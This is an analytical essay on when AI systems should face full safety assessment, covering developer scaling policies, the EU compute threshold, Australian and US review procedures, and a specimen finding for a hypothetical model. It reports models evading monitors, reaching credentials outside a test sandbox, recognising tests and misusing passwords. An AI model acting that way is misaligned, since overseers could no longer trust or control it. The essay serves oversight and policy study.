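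There is a good case for putting safeguards first. They work at once, while a study may take months, and testers can often measure how well a safeguard works even if they can't measure the hazard. Suppose Tern's company adds a monitor that stops unauthorised use of passwords. The 300 clean runs were compatible with up to 10,000 violations a year, and the company can tolerate ten. If there were 10,000, the monitor would have to stop 99.9% of them. By the rule of three, the company could show this by staging 3,000 different violations and checking that the monitor stops every one. That is a lot of work, but it is only a hundredth of the 300,000 clean runs the company would need without a monitor.

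The calculation is valid only if the staged violations resemble those Tern would commit. Astra can evade some monitors, which suggests the resemblance may not hold. Safeguards may also cover only part of the hazard that prompted them. The threshold for Opus 4 included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its new classifiers initially covered only biological ones.

A full assessment would examine who can use the system without the safeguards, what happens when the safeguards fail, and whether a less capable or more restricted version would meet the same need. If Anthropic had examined the first question thoroughly in 2025, it might have noticed sooner that its contractors were working without classifiers. Precautionary classification is often a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but the review should continue afterward.

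### Developers judge their own evidence

In both versions of Anthropic's policy, the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is good enough. thezvi summed up the objection to Version 3.0 as "They decide what is a good argument." The same people also want to release the model. Most of the difficult results are ambiguous, and even an honest person with a stake in the answer will tend to interpret them in favor of release.

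Anthropic replies that it lets other people scrutinize its reasoning. Under Version 3.4, at least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, staff can report breaches anonymously, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures. External reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

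Anthropic must obtain an external review in only two cases: when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information, or when the Trust asks for one. In February 2026 the company said that none of its current models required a review yet, though it was running pilots.

Outsiders do test the models themselves. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Dianne Penn, a research manager at Anthropic, said "pacing is not like pausing" and that the company had lengthened its testing and added new types of evaluation.

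Anthropic still had to use judgement after longer testing. It put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for testing, where most tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic admitted made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low. Someone else could have asked for a fuller study based on the same two results.

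Anthropic has sometimes judged itself harshly. It disclosed the missing classifiers, and in August 2026 it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. But both corrections came after the models were in use. When harm is hard to undo, published self-assessment is a poor way to prevent mistakes, even though it can reveal them.

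Governments can also overrule a developer. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over safety concerns. It lifted the limits on Fable after Anthropic added classifiers that blocked more hacking tasks, so safeguards again resolved a dispute about capability.

### Developers can rewrite the rule

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Some of the changes improved it. One replaced the original requirement to test every three months, which left teams too little time to test well, and another gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews.

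Other changes are harder to defend because of their timing. In May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal the weights. Anthropic said the main danger was many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft. That may well be right, but the company reached this view just as the standard was about to apply.

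Two months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying this added needless complexity. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered whether the company had technically broken its original promise, since it had only treated Opus 4 as if it needed ASL-3. A precautionary label can leave people unsure which other duties apply. The rule should state that treating a threshold as crossed has all the same consequences as crossing it.

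A dispute over automated research involves both criticisms. thezvi reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. The estimate was for an internal model somewhat different from Mythos 5.2. thezvi objected strongly when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, which includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress.

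Anthropic had revised that threshold in July to make clear that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross it, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. If METR's figure compares research with and without AI, the figure and Anthropic's decision could both be correct. Anthropic had a serious reason for this definition, since it wanted to detect self-reinforcing AI progress that keeps accelerating. But the revision also made the threshold harder to reach as the evidence was getting close to it.

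Anthropic calls the policy a living document and argues that nobody could have written adequate rules in 2023 for the models of 2026. This argument is persuasive, because a company that could never revise its rules would still be relying on biology tests that every model now passes. Anthropic records changes to the policy publicly, and its board must approve them after consulting the Trust.

OpenAI handled this problem better in one respect. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but it still judged Astra by the existing definition of Critical and accepted the unwelcome result. A developer could adopt a general rule that when it changes its triggers, any model already in training or under review must also be judged by the old ones.

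## Triggers in AI law and government procedure

Several governments now have laws or procedures for deciding which AI systems get closer review, and developers can't rewrite a statute as they can their own triggers. Most of these rules rely on something easier to determine than the likelihood of harm, such as how much computing power was used in training. This works only if the substitute identifies the systems that need closer review.

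### The European compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". These are mainly models with high-impact capabilities, meaning roughly that they match the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). That threshold still applied in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, but the Commission must change it when necessary to keep up with the technology.

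A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of weights in a model by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion weights would need about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is just under the threshold, and would slightly exceed it with 17 trillion tokens.

A compute trigger suits an untestable hazard because it is recognisable and can take effect before any testing. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a model's provider (the company that supplies it) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power to a large training run in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out, so they usually know early that they will meet the condition. The notice may therefore be due before training ends,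 according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

To rebut the presumption, the provider must present substantiated arguments that, "exceptionally", the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the arguments must rest on the model's capabilities, so a promise of good safeguards would probably not be enough. The Commission must reject the arguments if the provider can't demonstrate that the model poses no systemic risk.

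That is close to a rule-out standard. If Tern's training had taken 2 × 10^25 operations, the 300 clean runs would not exempt the company from the extra duties, because they are inconclusive and so demonstrate nothing about what Tern can do.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the amount of compute. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

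The Commission doesn't have to estimate the probability of harm here either, but it now has to make the case, so the 10^25 threshold determines who has the burden of proof. If two models had identical, inconclusive test results, a small difference in compute could mean that the doubt counted against one provider and in favour of the other. Any numerical threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but this matters more when nobody can measure the hazard, because whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose.

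A fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes the threshold as an initial one, which officials should adjust and supplement with benchmarks. In July 2025 it covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models it covers, and today's leading models are far more capable than either.

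The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines on these duties aren't legally binding, but its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page says that they will guide enforcement.

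### The Code of Practice and safety margins

Providers of models with systemic risk must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but CSET considers it unclear what that means in practice. Much of the detail is in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) starts with identifying risks. Signatories must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others.

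A fixed list prevents a signatory from leaving out loss of control on the grounds that the tests are immature. This is an advantage over OpenAI's tracked categories, which could include a hazard only if the company could measure it. The fixed list also helps explain why manipulation returned to OpenAI's public documents in 2026.

Kris Yotam's wiki page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that signatories must eventually estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk. Before release, they compare each risk with tiers they have set in advance, allow for the effect of safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also add a safety margin. *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, explains that the margin is needed because earlier evaluations may have had gaps and people may get round the safeguards.

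Suppose a provider decides that a model is unacceptable if it can complete 20% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. In testing, the model completes six of 50 tasks, or 12%. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval extends up to about 24%. Suppose also that in past rounds, better elicitation later raised scores by half. Raising the upper limit by half gives 36%, well above the 20% threshold. To stay under 20% after both corrections, the model could have completed at most one of the 50 tasks.

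A margin has to start from a measurement, however, such as the results of the 50 hacking tasks or Tern's 300 runs. A company with no test for a hazard has no such measurement, so a margin of any size won't help. The company still has to estimate the likelihood, and that estimate may be little more than the opinion of whoever fills in the document. The sensible course would be to treat the risk as unacceptable until a fuller study gives some basis for the estimate, though a company eager to release might prefer a low guess with a margin that looks generous.

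The code normally requires a signatory to bring in independent evaluators, but the signatory may skip them if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a related exemption from publishing summaries, for models that are "similarly safe or safer". Such exemptions are a good way to handle modest updates, and they limit the time wasted as the compute threshold ages.

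The exemption's weakness is that similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, which provide little information once a benchmark is saturated. A newer model can therefore be exempted even if the hazard was never ruled out in the older one. For example, a second version of Tern could qualify after another 300 clean runs with the password hazard still unresolved. A reviewer should allow the exemption for a particular hazard only if someone has properly assessed that hazard in the older model.

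Signatories may also skip the independent evaluators if they can't find qualified ones. This exemption is understandable, but it is likely to apply where outside scrutiny would be most useful, because qualified evaluators are probably scarcest for the least understood hazards.

### The Australian government's questionnaire

Australia's federal government has a two-level procedure that looks a lot like American environmental review. It covers agencies' own use of AI, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) explains the forms that officials fill in. Agencies must apply the procedure to new uses by 15 December 2026 and to existing ones by 30 April 2027, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*. An official goes through these steps:

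1. Check whether the use is in scope. It is if misuse or failure could cause "more than insignificant harm", if the public will deal with the AI directly, or if it meets one of several other conditions. Early experiments are exempt if they commit the agency to nothing, put nobody at risk of harm and create no privacy or security risk.
2. Describe the problem, the expected benefits, the people affected and any way of solving the problem without AI.
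3. For each of eight kinds of risk, such as unfair discrimination or loss of privacy, rate the likelihood from "rare" to "almost certain" and the consequence from "insignificant" to "severe". A table converts each pair into low, medium or high. The highest rating becomes the overall rating.
4. If every risk is low, recommend that the assessment end there. A second official must agree.

If any risk is medium or high, the Digital Transformation Agency's *4. Threshold assessment outcome* gives an agency three options: complete a full assessment, change the AI's scope or function until every risk is low, or give up the project. The full assessment has eight more sections, on subjects including fairness, safety, privacy and how people can challenge a decision.

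The table in step 3 requires a likelihood, which the official may not have. The next table shows the lowest and highest results for each consequence, using the ratings in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*. These ratings match those in the 2024 pilot of the tool.

| Consequence | Rating if the harm is rare | Rating if the harm is almost certain |
|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Low | Medium |
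| Minor | Low | Medium |
| Moderate | Low | High |
| Major | Medium | High |
| Severe | Medium | High |

A major or severe harm is rated medium risk even if it is rare, so the official can tell that a full assessment is due without estimating the likelihood. This is the procedure's best feature for untestable hazards, because an official who can convincingly describe a catastrophe can't avoid the assessment by calling it improbable.

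For lesser harms the likelihood matters, and under the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Inherent risk assessment*, officials should choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree. If the likelihood is completely unknown, the higher rating is at least medium for every level of harm, so even an insignificant harm would lead to a full assessment, which can't be what anyone intended. In practice an official usually knows that a trivial harm is not almost certain, and the rule probably works best for choosing between two neighbouring ratings.

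Suppose an agency wants Tern to help process benefit claims. If Tern misused a password, it could expose the private records of a large part of the population. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* would class that as at least a major consequence. The likelihood is unknown, so the rating is high. A senior executive or board must then oversee the project, and if it goes ahead, the agency must review it at least once every 12 months.

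The agency could avoid this by giving Tern no access to passwords, because that changes Tern's function. Adding a monitor would not be enough, because officials must now rate the risk before counting any new controls. The pilot version, described in the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment*, let them count planned controls. The change avoids the problem Judge Reinhardt saw at Glacier Bay, where officials relied on precautions without knowing the size of the harm.

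A more basic limitation is that the procedure examines uses of AI, not the models themselves. The official who rates Tern works for a customer of the company that developed it, and she may not know how the company trained it or what happened in its tests. The Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies with novel uses to consider effects the tool doesn't cover and to take technical advice. But a benefits agency is poorly placed to find out whether a model recognises tests, so someone with access to the model has to do that earlier.

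### State and federal triggers in the United States

American states have mostly used size as the trigger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

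A developer of that size must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk. This broadly means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

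These duties apply whether or not anyone thinks a disaster is likely. But the law counts only a "foreseeable and material" risk as catastrophic and lets the company design its own assessment methods. The company could therefore report that it had found no material risk from a hazard it couldn't test, and the law doesn't require an independent audit that might challenge this finding.

Incidents are a separate trigger in SB 53. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report is useful, but the law doesn't require a new assessment of the model involved. Requiring one would be better, at least when nobody can explain the incident.

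New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it uses much the same thresholds as California's law, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

The federal government has used a different trigger for its own agencies. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which required agencies to test AI and write an impact assessment before putting it to a "high-impact" use. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

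Again, an agency doesn't have to know the probability of failure, only what it will use the output for, which it normally does know. This works well for a system that helps decide who gets a disability benefit, but badly for Tern, which might be used mostly to format spreadsheets. No important decision depends on the spreadsheets, so an official could reasonably conclude that the use isn't high-impact, even though the danger is that Tern will do something nobody asked it to do.

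### How proxies, questionnaires and judgement fail

A proxy is quick to apply and hard to dispute. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model used more than 10^25 operations, and a company can't change the result by hiring a more optimistic expert. But the model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would fall outside the European presumption even if its developer had trained it intensively on breaking into computers, while GPT-4 remains above the threshold after years of public use. Revenue is a worse proxy for danger than compute, because a well-funded start-up with no products has no revenue, however capable its model is.

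Unlike a count of operations, a questionnaire can take account of what a system will do and whom it might harm, but its answers depend on the judgment of the person giving them. An official who has never heard of an agent exceeding its authority might rate the harm as moderate and the likelihood as rare, get a low rating and not go on to a full assessment. A colleague with a chatbot that gives out library opening hours might have to do a full assessment because he rated the chance of a minor mistake as possible, which produces a medium rating.

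iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that New South Wales replaced its "subjective self-assessments" with a process that sets the level of oversight automatically and could take less than half an hour. That should stop two officials from rating the same chatbot differently, but it won't help if neither knows about the hazard, and a quick form may discourage them from looking for it.

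Judgement can cover cases that the designers of a proxy or form did not foresee. For example, the Commission could designate a small model because of a surprising incident. But someone has to know about the system and be willing to act, and officials might never hear of a small model that a company trained purely for its own research. Too much alarm can also distort judgement, as when the council in Sydney refused Telstra's antennas against the advice of its own officers.

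Since the three kinds of trigger fail for different reasons, a regulator can miss fewer dangerous systems by using more than one. In Western Australia, a government agency's project goes to an advisory board if its risk after safeguards is mid-range or higher, or if it meets another condition such as a total cost above $5 million, according to the WA Government. Cost is a poor measure of danger, but the cost condition still applies when an official rates the risk too low.

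Combining triggers can catch more dangerous systems, but also more harmless ones. Suppose a proxy and a questionnaire each miss 30% of dangerous systems and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If either is enough to require a full assessment, the regulator misses only 9% of the dangerous systems but flags 36% of the harmless ones. The real benefit would be smaller, because a novel hazard may well escape both.

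It helps to use the triggers for different purposes. A proxy should determine which systems must be screened, since it can be applied early and without expertise. Screeners can then apply Preston's demand for evidence of a threat and the European rule-out standard, so the developer of a wrongly flagged model would face only a short review. The Commission's power to designate shows how officials could add a system that the proxy missed.

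### Regulating developers instead of models

Dean Ball, the critic of broad impact assessments, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating the largest AI developers as companies rather than regulating individual models. The trigger would be something like a company's annual spending on AI research, and the duties would cover how the company works in general.

The case for basing the trigger on the company instead of the model is quite strong for hazards that nobody can test. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models and depended on how well the developer had secured its training and testing environments. A rule that applies only to finished models comes too late to address such incidents. Companies also update their models so often that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, whereas it is usually clear which company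 is responsible. A spending threshold also leaves out dentists, university laboratories and most start-ups, even if their models exceed some threshold for computing operations.

Companies would also find it harder to avoid the rule by adjusting a single training run, because a company that kept a model at 9 × 10^24 operations would still spend billions on AI.

Regulating by company can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. If cheaper methods let a firm of 30 people build a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, a rule that covers only big spenders would not apply to it. The firm could even publish the weights. This may be rare while frontier training costs so much, but it becomes more likely as costs fall.

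A trigger based on a developer's size can also cover too much. A large developer makes many products, and most of them need no special study. Its size is a good reason to require it to keep records, secure its computers and screen its models, but not to require a full assessment of its speech-to-text tool.

Even if the law regulates the developer, somebody still has to decide which of the company's models and practices need a full assessment rather than a short finding. California's law already combines the developer's revenue with the compute behind its models to choose which companies to cover, but it leaves that decision largely to the developer's own framework. A legislature could keep those thresholds and write the trigger for a full assessment into the law. It would also need something like the Commission's power of designation to cover the firm of 30 people.

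## Writing a short finding that can be checked and reopened

Many AI systems will stay below the trigger for a full assessment, whoever sets it, and a reviewer will have to write a short finding for each one. The finding is easy to write when tests have excluded every credible hazard. It is harder when a hazard remains untested but the proposed use, such as a small trial, is too limited to justify a full assessment. The finding should let other people check the reviewer's reasoning and tell when it no longer applies.

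### What the finding should contain

An AI reviewer could largely copy the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule for the agency's own short findings. Under eCFR's *Findings of no significant impact*, a finding must include the short assessment or a summary of it, brief reasons, any safeguards that the conclusion depends on, the date and the responsible official's signature. The official may issue a finding only if the assessment supports it, and must otherwise prepare a full statement. The rule does more than the 2023 statute to settle what happens when an assessment ends in "unknown", because such an assessment hardly supports a finding of no significant harm.

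The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) also offers agencies a non-binding model, the *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*. Under it, an agency must make clear when information is missing because it costs too much to obtain or because nobody knows how to obtain it. An untestable hazard fits the second case well.

Admitting the gap is not enough. *Judicial Review of an Agency's Decision* (Hoskins, 1988) explains that the D.C. Circuit asked, among other things, whether an agency had identified the relevant concerns and made a convincing case that the effects were insignificant. NIH did neither in its one sentence on escaping bacteria.

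For an AI system with an untested hazard, the finding should state:

1. The hazards considered, including any the reviewer left out and why.
2. The evidence on each hazard, including how easily the tests could have missed it.
3. What remains unknown.
4. Why the unknowns do not require a full assessment.
5. The conditions the conclusion depends on, such as a limit on users.
6. Who made the decision, and who checked it.
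7. When the finding expires.

The fourth item is the hardest to write. A reviewer might argue that the use is too small to cause serious harm even if the hazard is real, that a restriction removes the route to the harm, or that, under the break-even rule, an assessment would cost more than it could save. "We found no evidence of harm" is not enough, because a weak test would produce the same result.

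EPA requires an issue date but no expiry date. CEQ's template lets an agency rely on an assessment of a whole programme for five years before re-examining it, unless something substantial changes. ChatGPT did not exist five years before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A finding about an AI system should therefore expire within months, or sooner if the developer changes the model.

### Findings that depend on promised safeguards

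An agency that expects a project to do significant harm can sometimes avoid a full statement by promising to reduce the harm. American lawyers call the result a mitigated finding of no significant impact. In 1981 CEQ advised that safeguards devised during a short review did not remove the need for a full statement. It later accepted such findings, with conditions, in *Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring* (2011).

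By then agencies had relied on such findings for decades. The environmental lawyer Rachael Rawlins, in *Institutionalizing the Mitigated FONSI* (2007), called them the predominant form of review. She cited CEQ figures showing that agencies prepared about 2,000 full statements in 1973, counting drafts and supplements, but averaged 508 a year between 1990 and 1995. By 1993 agencies were writing about 50,000 short assessments a year.

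Those totals don't separate out the short findings that depended on safeguards. Hoskins, an Army lawyer, gave more direct evidence. The Army Corps of Engineers received about 10,000 permit applications a year and wrote very few full statements, partly because applicants offered safeguards to "buy down" the expected harm. But the Corps also counted only some of a project's effects, and many projects seemed harmless anyway.

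Rawlins's main example was the Longhorn pipeline in Texas. Its owners wanted to send gasoline, jet fuel and diesel through a crude oil pipeline that was more than 50 years old and had a history of leaks. Federal agencies wrote a 1,200-page assessment and a short finding that depended on 40 safeguards. The summary gave an expected leak rate of 0.00007 per mile per year, which looks negligible but comes to about 2.5 leaks over 700 miles and 50 years. The estimate came from a curve drawn through one real data point and two hypothetical ones. The drafters admitted that their method was very uncertain, but only in the body of the assessment and its appendices.

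The trial judge upheld the finding because the law required him to defer to the agencies, though he wrote that people near the pipeline could "only hope and pray" that the safeguards would work. The appeals court agreed with the result and thought a full statement would waste time, since the agencies had already done the equivalent work.

The agencies also argued that companies offer more safeguards when it lets them avoid a full statement. Rawlins called this argument conjecture. It is plausible, and a developer might well restrict an AI model for the same reason. But a full statement would have had to compare the old pipe properly with new pipe, an alternative the agencies considered only briefly. A finding built on safeguards tends to improve the developer's existing plan and leave better plans unexamined.

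The safeguards may also never materialise. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) pointed out that agencies did not always carry out their promises, and often nobody could tell whether the safeguards had worked. CEQ's 2011 guidance tried to fix this. It told agencies to:

- describe each safeguard in terms of a measurable result;
- promise only what they had the legal power and expected resources to deliver;
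- check, in important cases, both that the safeguard was in place and that it worked;
- act if it failed.

CEQ has since withdrawn the guidance, according to its *Memorandum for Heads of Federal Departments and Agencies*. CEQ's current template allows a finding to depend on either enforceable requirements or voluntary commitments. EPA's rule is stricter: the safeguards must be enforceable, the agency must monitor them, and the applicant must have the power to carry them out. EPA's rule suits AI better because a developer can switch off a software safeguard in seconds and outsiders may never notice.

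Checking whether a safeguard is in place separately from whether it works is especially useful for AI. Anthropic's classifiers were off for its contractors, so that safeguard was not in place. OpenAI's monitors were running when Astra evaded them in tests, so the problem was how well they worked.

### Access limits, tool restrictions and usage caps

Three common safeguards for AI systems limit who can use a model, what it can access and how much it can do, and each needs a different check.

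An access limit is most useful against misuse. The finding should say who may use the model and how the developer verifies their identity. Testers should then try to get in with false details or a borrowed account, and somebody should compare the list of active accounts with the list of approved users, which should include contractors and employees. An access limit does much less to stop a model that breaks rules on its own, because Tern is just as likely to misuse a password when the customer is approved.

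Restricting a system's tools can remove its means of causing a harm. If Tern cannot obtain a password, its tendency to misuse passwords matters much less. But blocking Tern's connection to a password manager would not be enough if customers also keep passwords in emails and code. Testers should hide passwords everywhere Tern can read and see whether it finds any.

A usage cap is the easiest safeguard to verify, because the developer only has to count tasks. It reduces the number of violations without changing the rate. If Tern broke the rules in 1% of tasks, a cap of 1,000 tasks would mean about ten violations instead of 10,000. A cap isn't enough if a single violation could be catastrophic, so it works best alongside a limit on what the model can access.

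### When to reopen a finding

A reviewer who reopened a finding for every new paper about AI would never finish. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). The Army Corps of Engineers had built about a third of a dam at Elk Creek, Oregon, after writing a full environmental impact statement in 1971 and a supplement in 1980. Two state biologists then wrote a memo suggesting that the dam would harm fishing downstream, and a new soil survey could be read as a sign that the water would be muddier than the Corps predicted. Four Oregon groups sued to make the Corps write another supplement.

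Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a unanimous Court, held that approval does not end an agency's duty to consider the environment. But an agency that had to revise its environmental impact statement for every new fact, he wrote, would be "always awaiting updated information only to find the new information outdated". An agency must write a supplement if some major federal action remains and the new information shows that this action will affect the environment significantly, in a way or to an extent the agency has not already considered.

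The Corps had hired two independent experts, who found serious faults in the study behind the biologists' memo. It had also written a report explaining why it did not need a supplement. The Court upheld that decision, though Stevens warned judges not to accept an agency's wish for finality without checking its reasons. *Acting with no regret* (Smith 2014) says that in practice courts usually give the agency's analysis substantial deference.

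*Marsh* concerned a full statement, but Stevens compared the decision to supplement one with the decision to write one, so the same two conditions can apply to a short finding. For AI, the first condition is that someone can still change something. This is true unless the company has published the weights, and even then the information should affect its next model.

The second condition asks whether the news undermines the reasons in the finding. The following events often will:

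- A new capability. Tern's successor can exploit the flaw that Tern could not, so the reason for excluding break-ins has gone.
- A new tool. The company gives Tern a web browser, which the original tests did not cover.
- Wider access. The trial grows from 20 users to 2,000, or the cap rises.
- An incident. Tern uses a password without permission, or a similar model at another company does.
- A better test. Someone finds a way to test Tern without it recognising the test.

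A failed safeguard should also reopen any finding that depended on it. CEQ's 2011 guidance advised agencies not to rely on the same safeguard in later reviews without a stronger backup plan.

Under CEQ's current template, the agency decides whether new information is substantial enough to reopen a finding. A company with a product to sell should have less freedom, so the reviewer should list in advance the events that would reopen it. Reopening need not lead to a full assessment. If the event does not change the conclusion, the reviewer could follow the Corps's example and write a page explaining why. Until that page is ready, the company should not widen access, and after a serious incident it should suspend the use.

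### Who should check the finding

Internal reviewers can work quickly and see almost everything, but they work for the company that wants to release the model. A second signature helps if the signer examines the case. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment outcome* requires the approving officer to be satisfied with the supporting analysis as well as to agree with the recommendation.

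Public review brings in people with no stake in the product. EPA publishes a preliminary finding, waits 30 days for comments and must answer the substantive ones before it proceeds. The public may know how people will use a product, but they can't examine an unreleased model. Companies also have good reasons to withhold some evidence, such as details that would help someone build a weapon.

Independent evaluators with confidential access can fill part of this gap. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding such evaluators, and the next month it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its risk assessments, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators.

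METR works at Anthropic on fairly generous terms. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks there and use the company's internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can remove only material in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. The team generally does not see customer data, privileged legal advice or the design of the models.

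Other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House accord that promises independent evaluation, but that term could mean any of these arrangements, or the very narrow access that OpenAI's embedded assessors reportedly have.

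SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the team arrived that METR had too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The right to publish partly answers the last point, but publishing a warning is much weaker than being able to stop a release. The security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", though he still thought the access was a real step forward.

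Six people can still usefully audit a sample. Suppose a company writes 200 short findings a year and 20 of them are bad. An evaluator who checked 20 at random would have a nearly 90% chance of picking at least one bad one. The company must not know in advance which findings the evaluator will choose.

For a small, reversible trial, internal review with a second signature and occasional outside audits should be enough. Before a wide release that depends on safeguards to prevent severe harm, an independent evaluator should examine the evidence and be free to publish any disagreement. The company should publish as much of each finding as it safely can.

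### A specimen decision for Tern

Tern's company wants to try the model on 500 real office tasks before selling it. The 300 clean runs give an upper bound of 1% on its violation rate, but that bound is optimistic, so suppose the rate is 2%. The trial would then produce about ten violations, which is as many as the company decided to tolerate in a year.

Bad luck or an even higher rate could produce more violations, so the company will check the log of every task before starting the next one and stop at the first violation it finds. If the checkers catch 60% of violations and their misses are unrelated, the chance of missing ten in a row is about 1 in 10,000. This safeguard doesn't depend on the 2% estimate, because a higher rate would end the trial sooner.

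A real finding would cover more hazards, but it could look like this.

| Line of the finding | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| Decision: Tern 1.0 may enter a trial without a full assessment. This finding does not cover general release. | Nobody can later quote the finding in support of a different use. |
| Hazards considered: using passwords without permission, and breaking into other organisations' computers. | A critic can see whether a hazard is missing. |
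| Break-ins: excluded for this version and these tools. Tern could not exploit a well-known flaw on a practice machine, despite training and many attempts. | The hazard requires a skill that Tern lacks. |
| Passwords: inconclusive. Tern committed no violations in 300 tasks. | The number of tasks shows how little the clean result can exclude. |
| Unknown: how often Tern misuses passwords on long or tempting tasks, and whether it recognised the tests. | The next reviewer knows which new evidence would matter. |
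| Why the trial needs no full assessment: there are few tasks, a person checks each one, and Tern can reach nothing that the company could not replace. | The conclusion depends on the limits, not on the clean test result. |
| Conditions: 500 tasks in total, 20 named employees, no overnight runs, no open internet access, and only copied files with customer data removed. | An auditor can check each condition against the company's records. |
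| Reopen if: Tern breaks a rule, a safeguard fails, the model or its tools change, access widens, a similar model causes an incident, or a better test appears. | The company agrees what counts before it has a reason to argue. |
| Decided by: the head of safety review, who has no part in the launch. Checked by: a second reviewer who has read the test logs. | Two named people are responsible, and neither gains from a quick approval. |
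| Expires: after 500 tasks or 90 days, whichever comes first. | A trial with no end is a release. |

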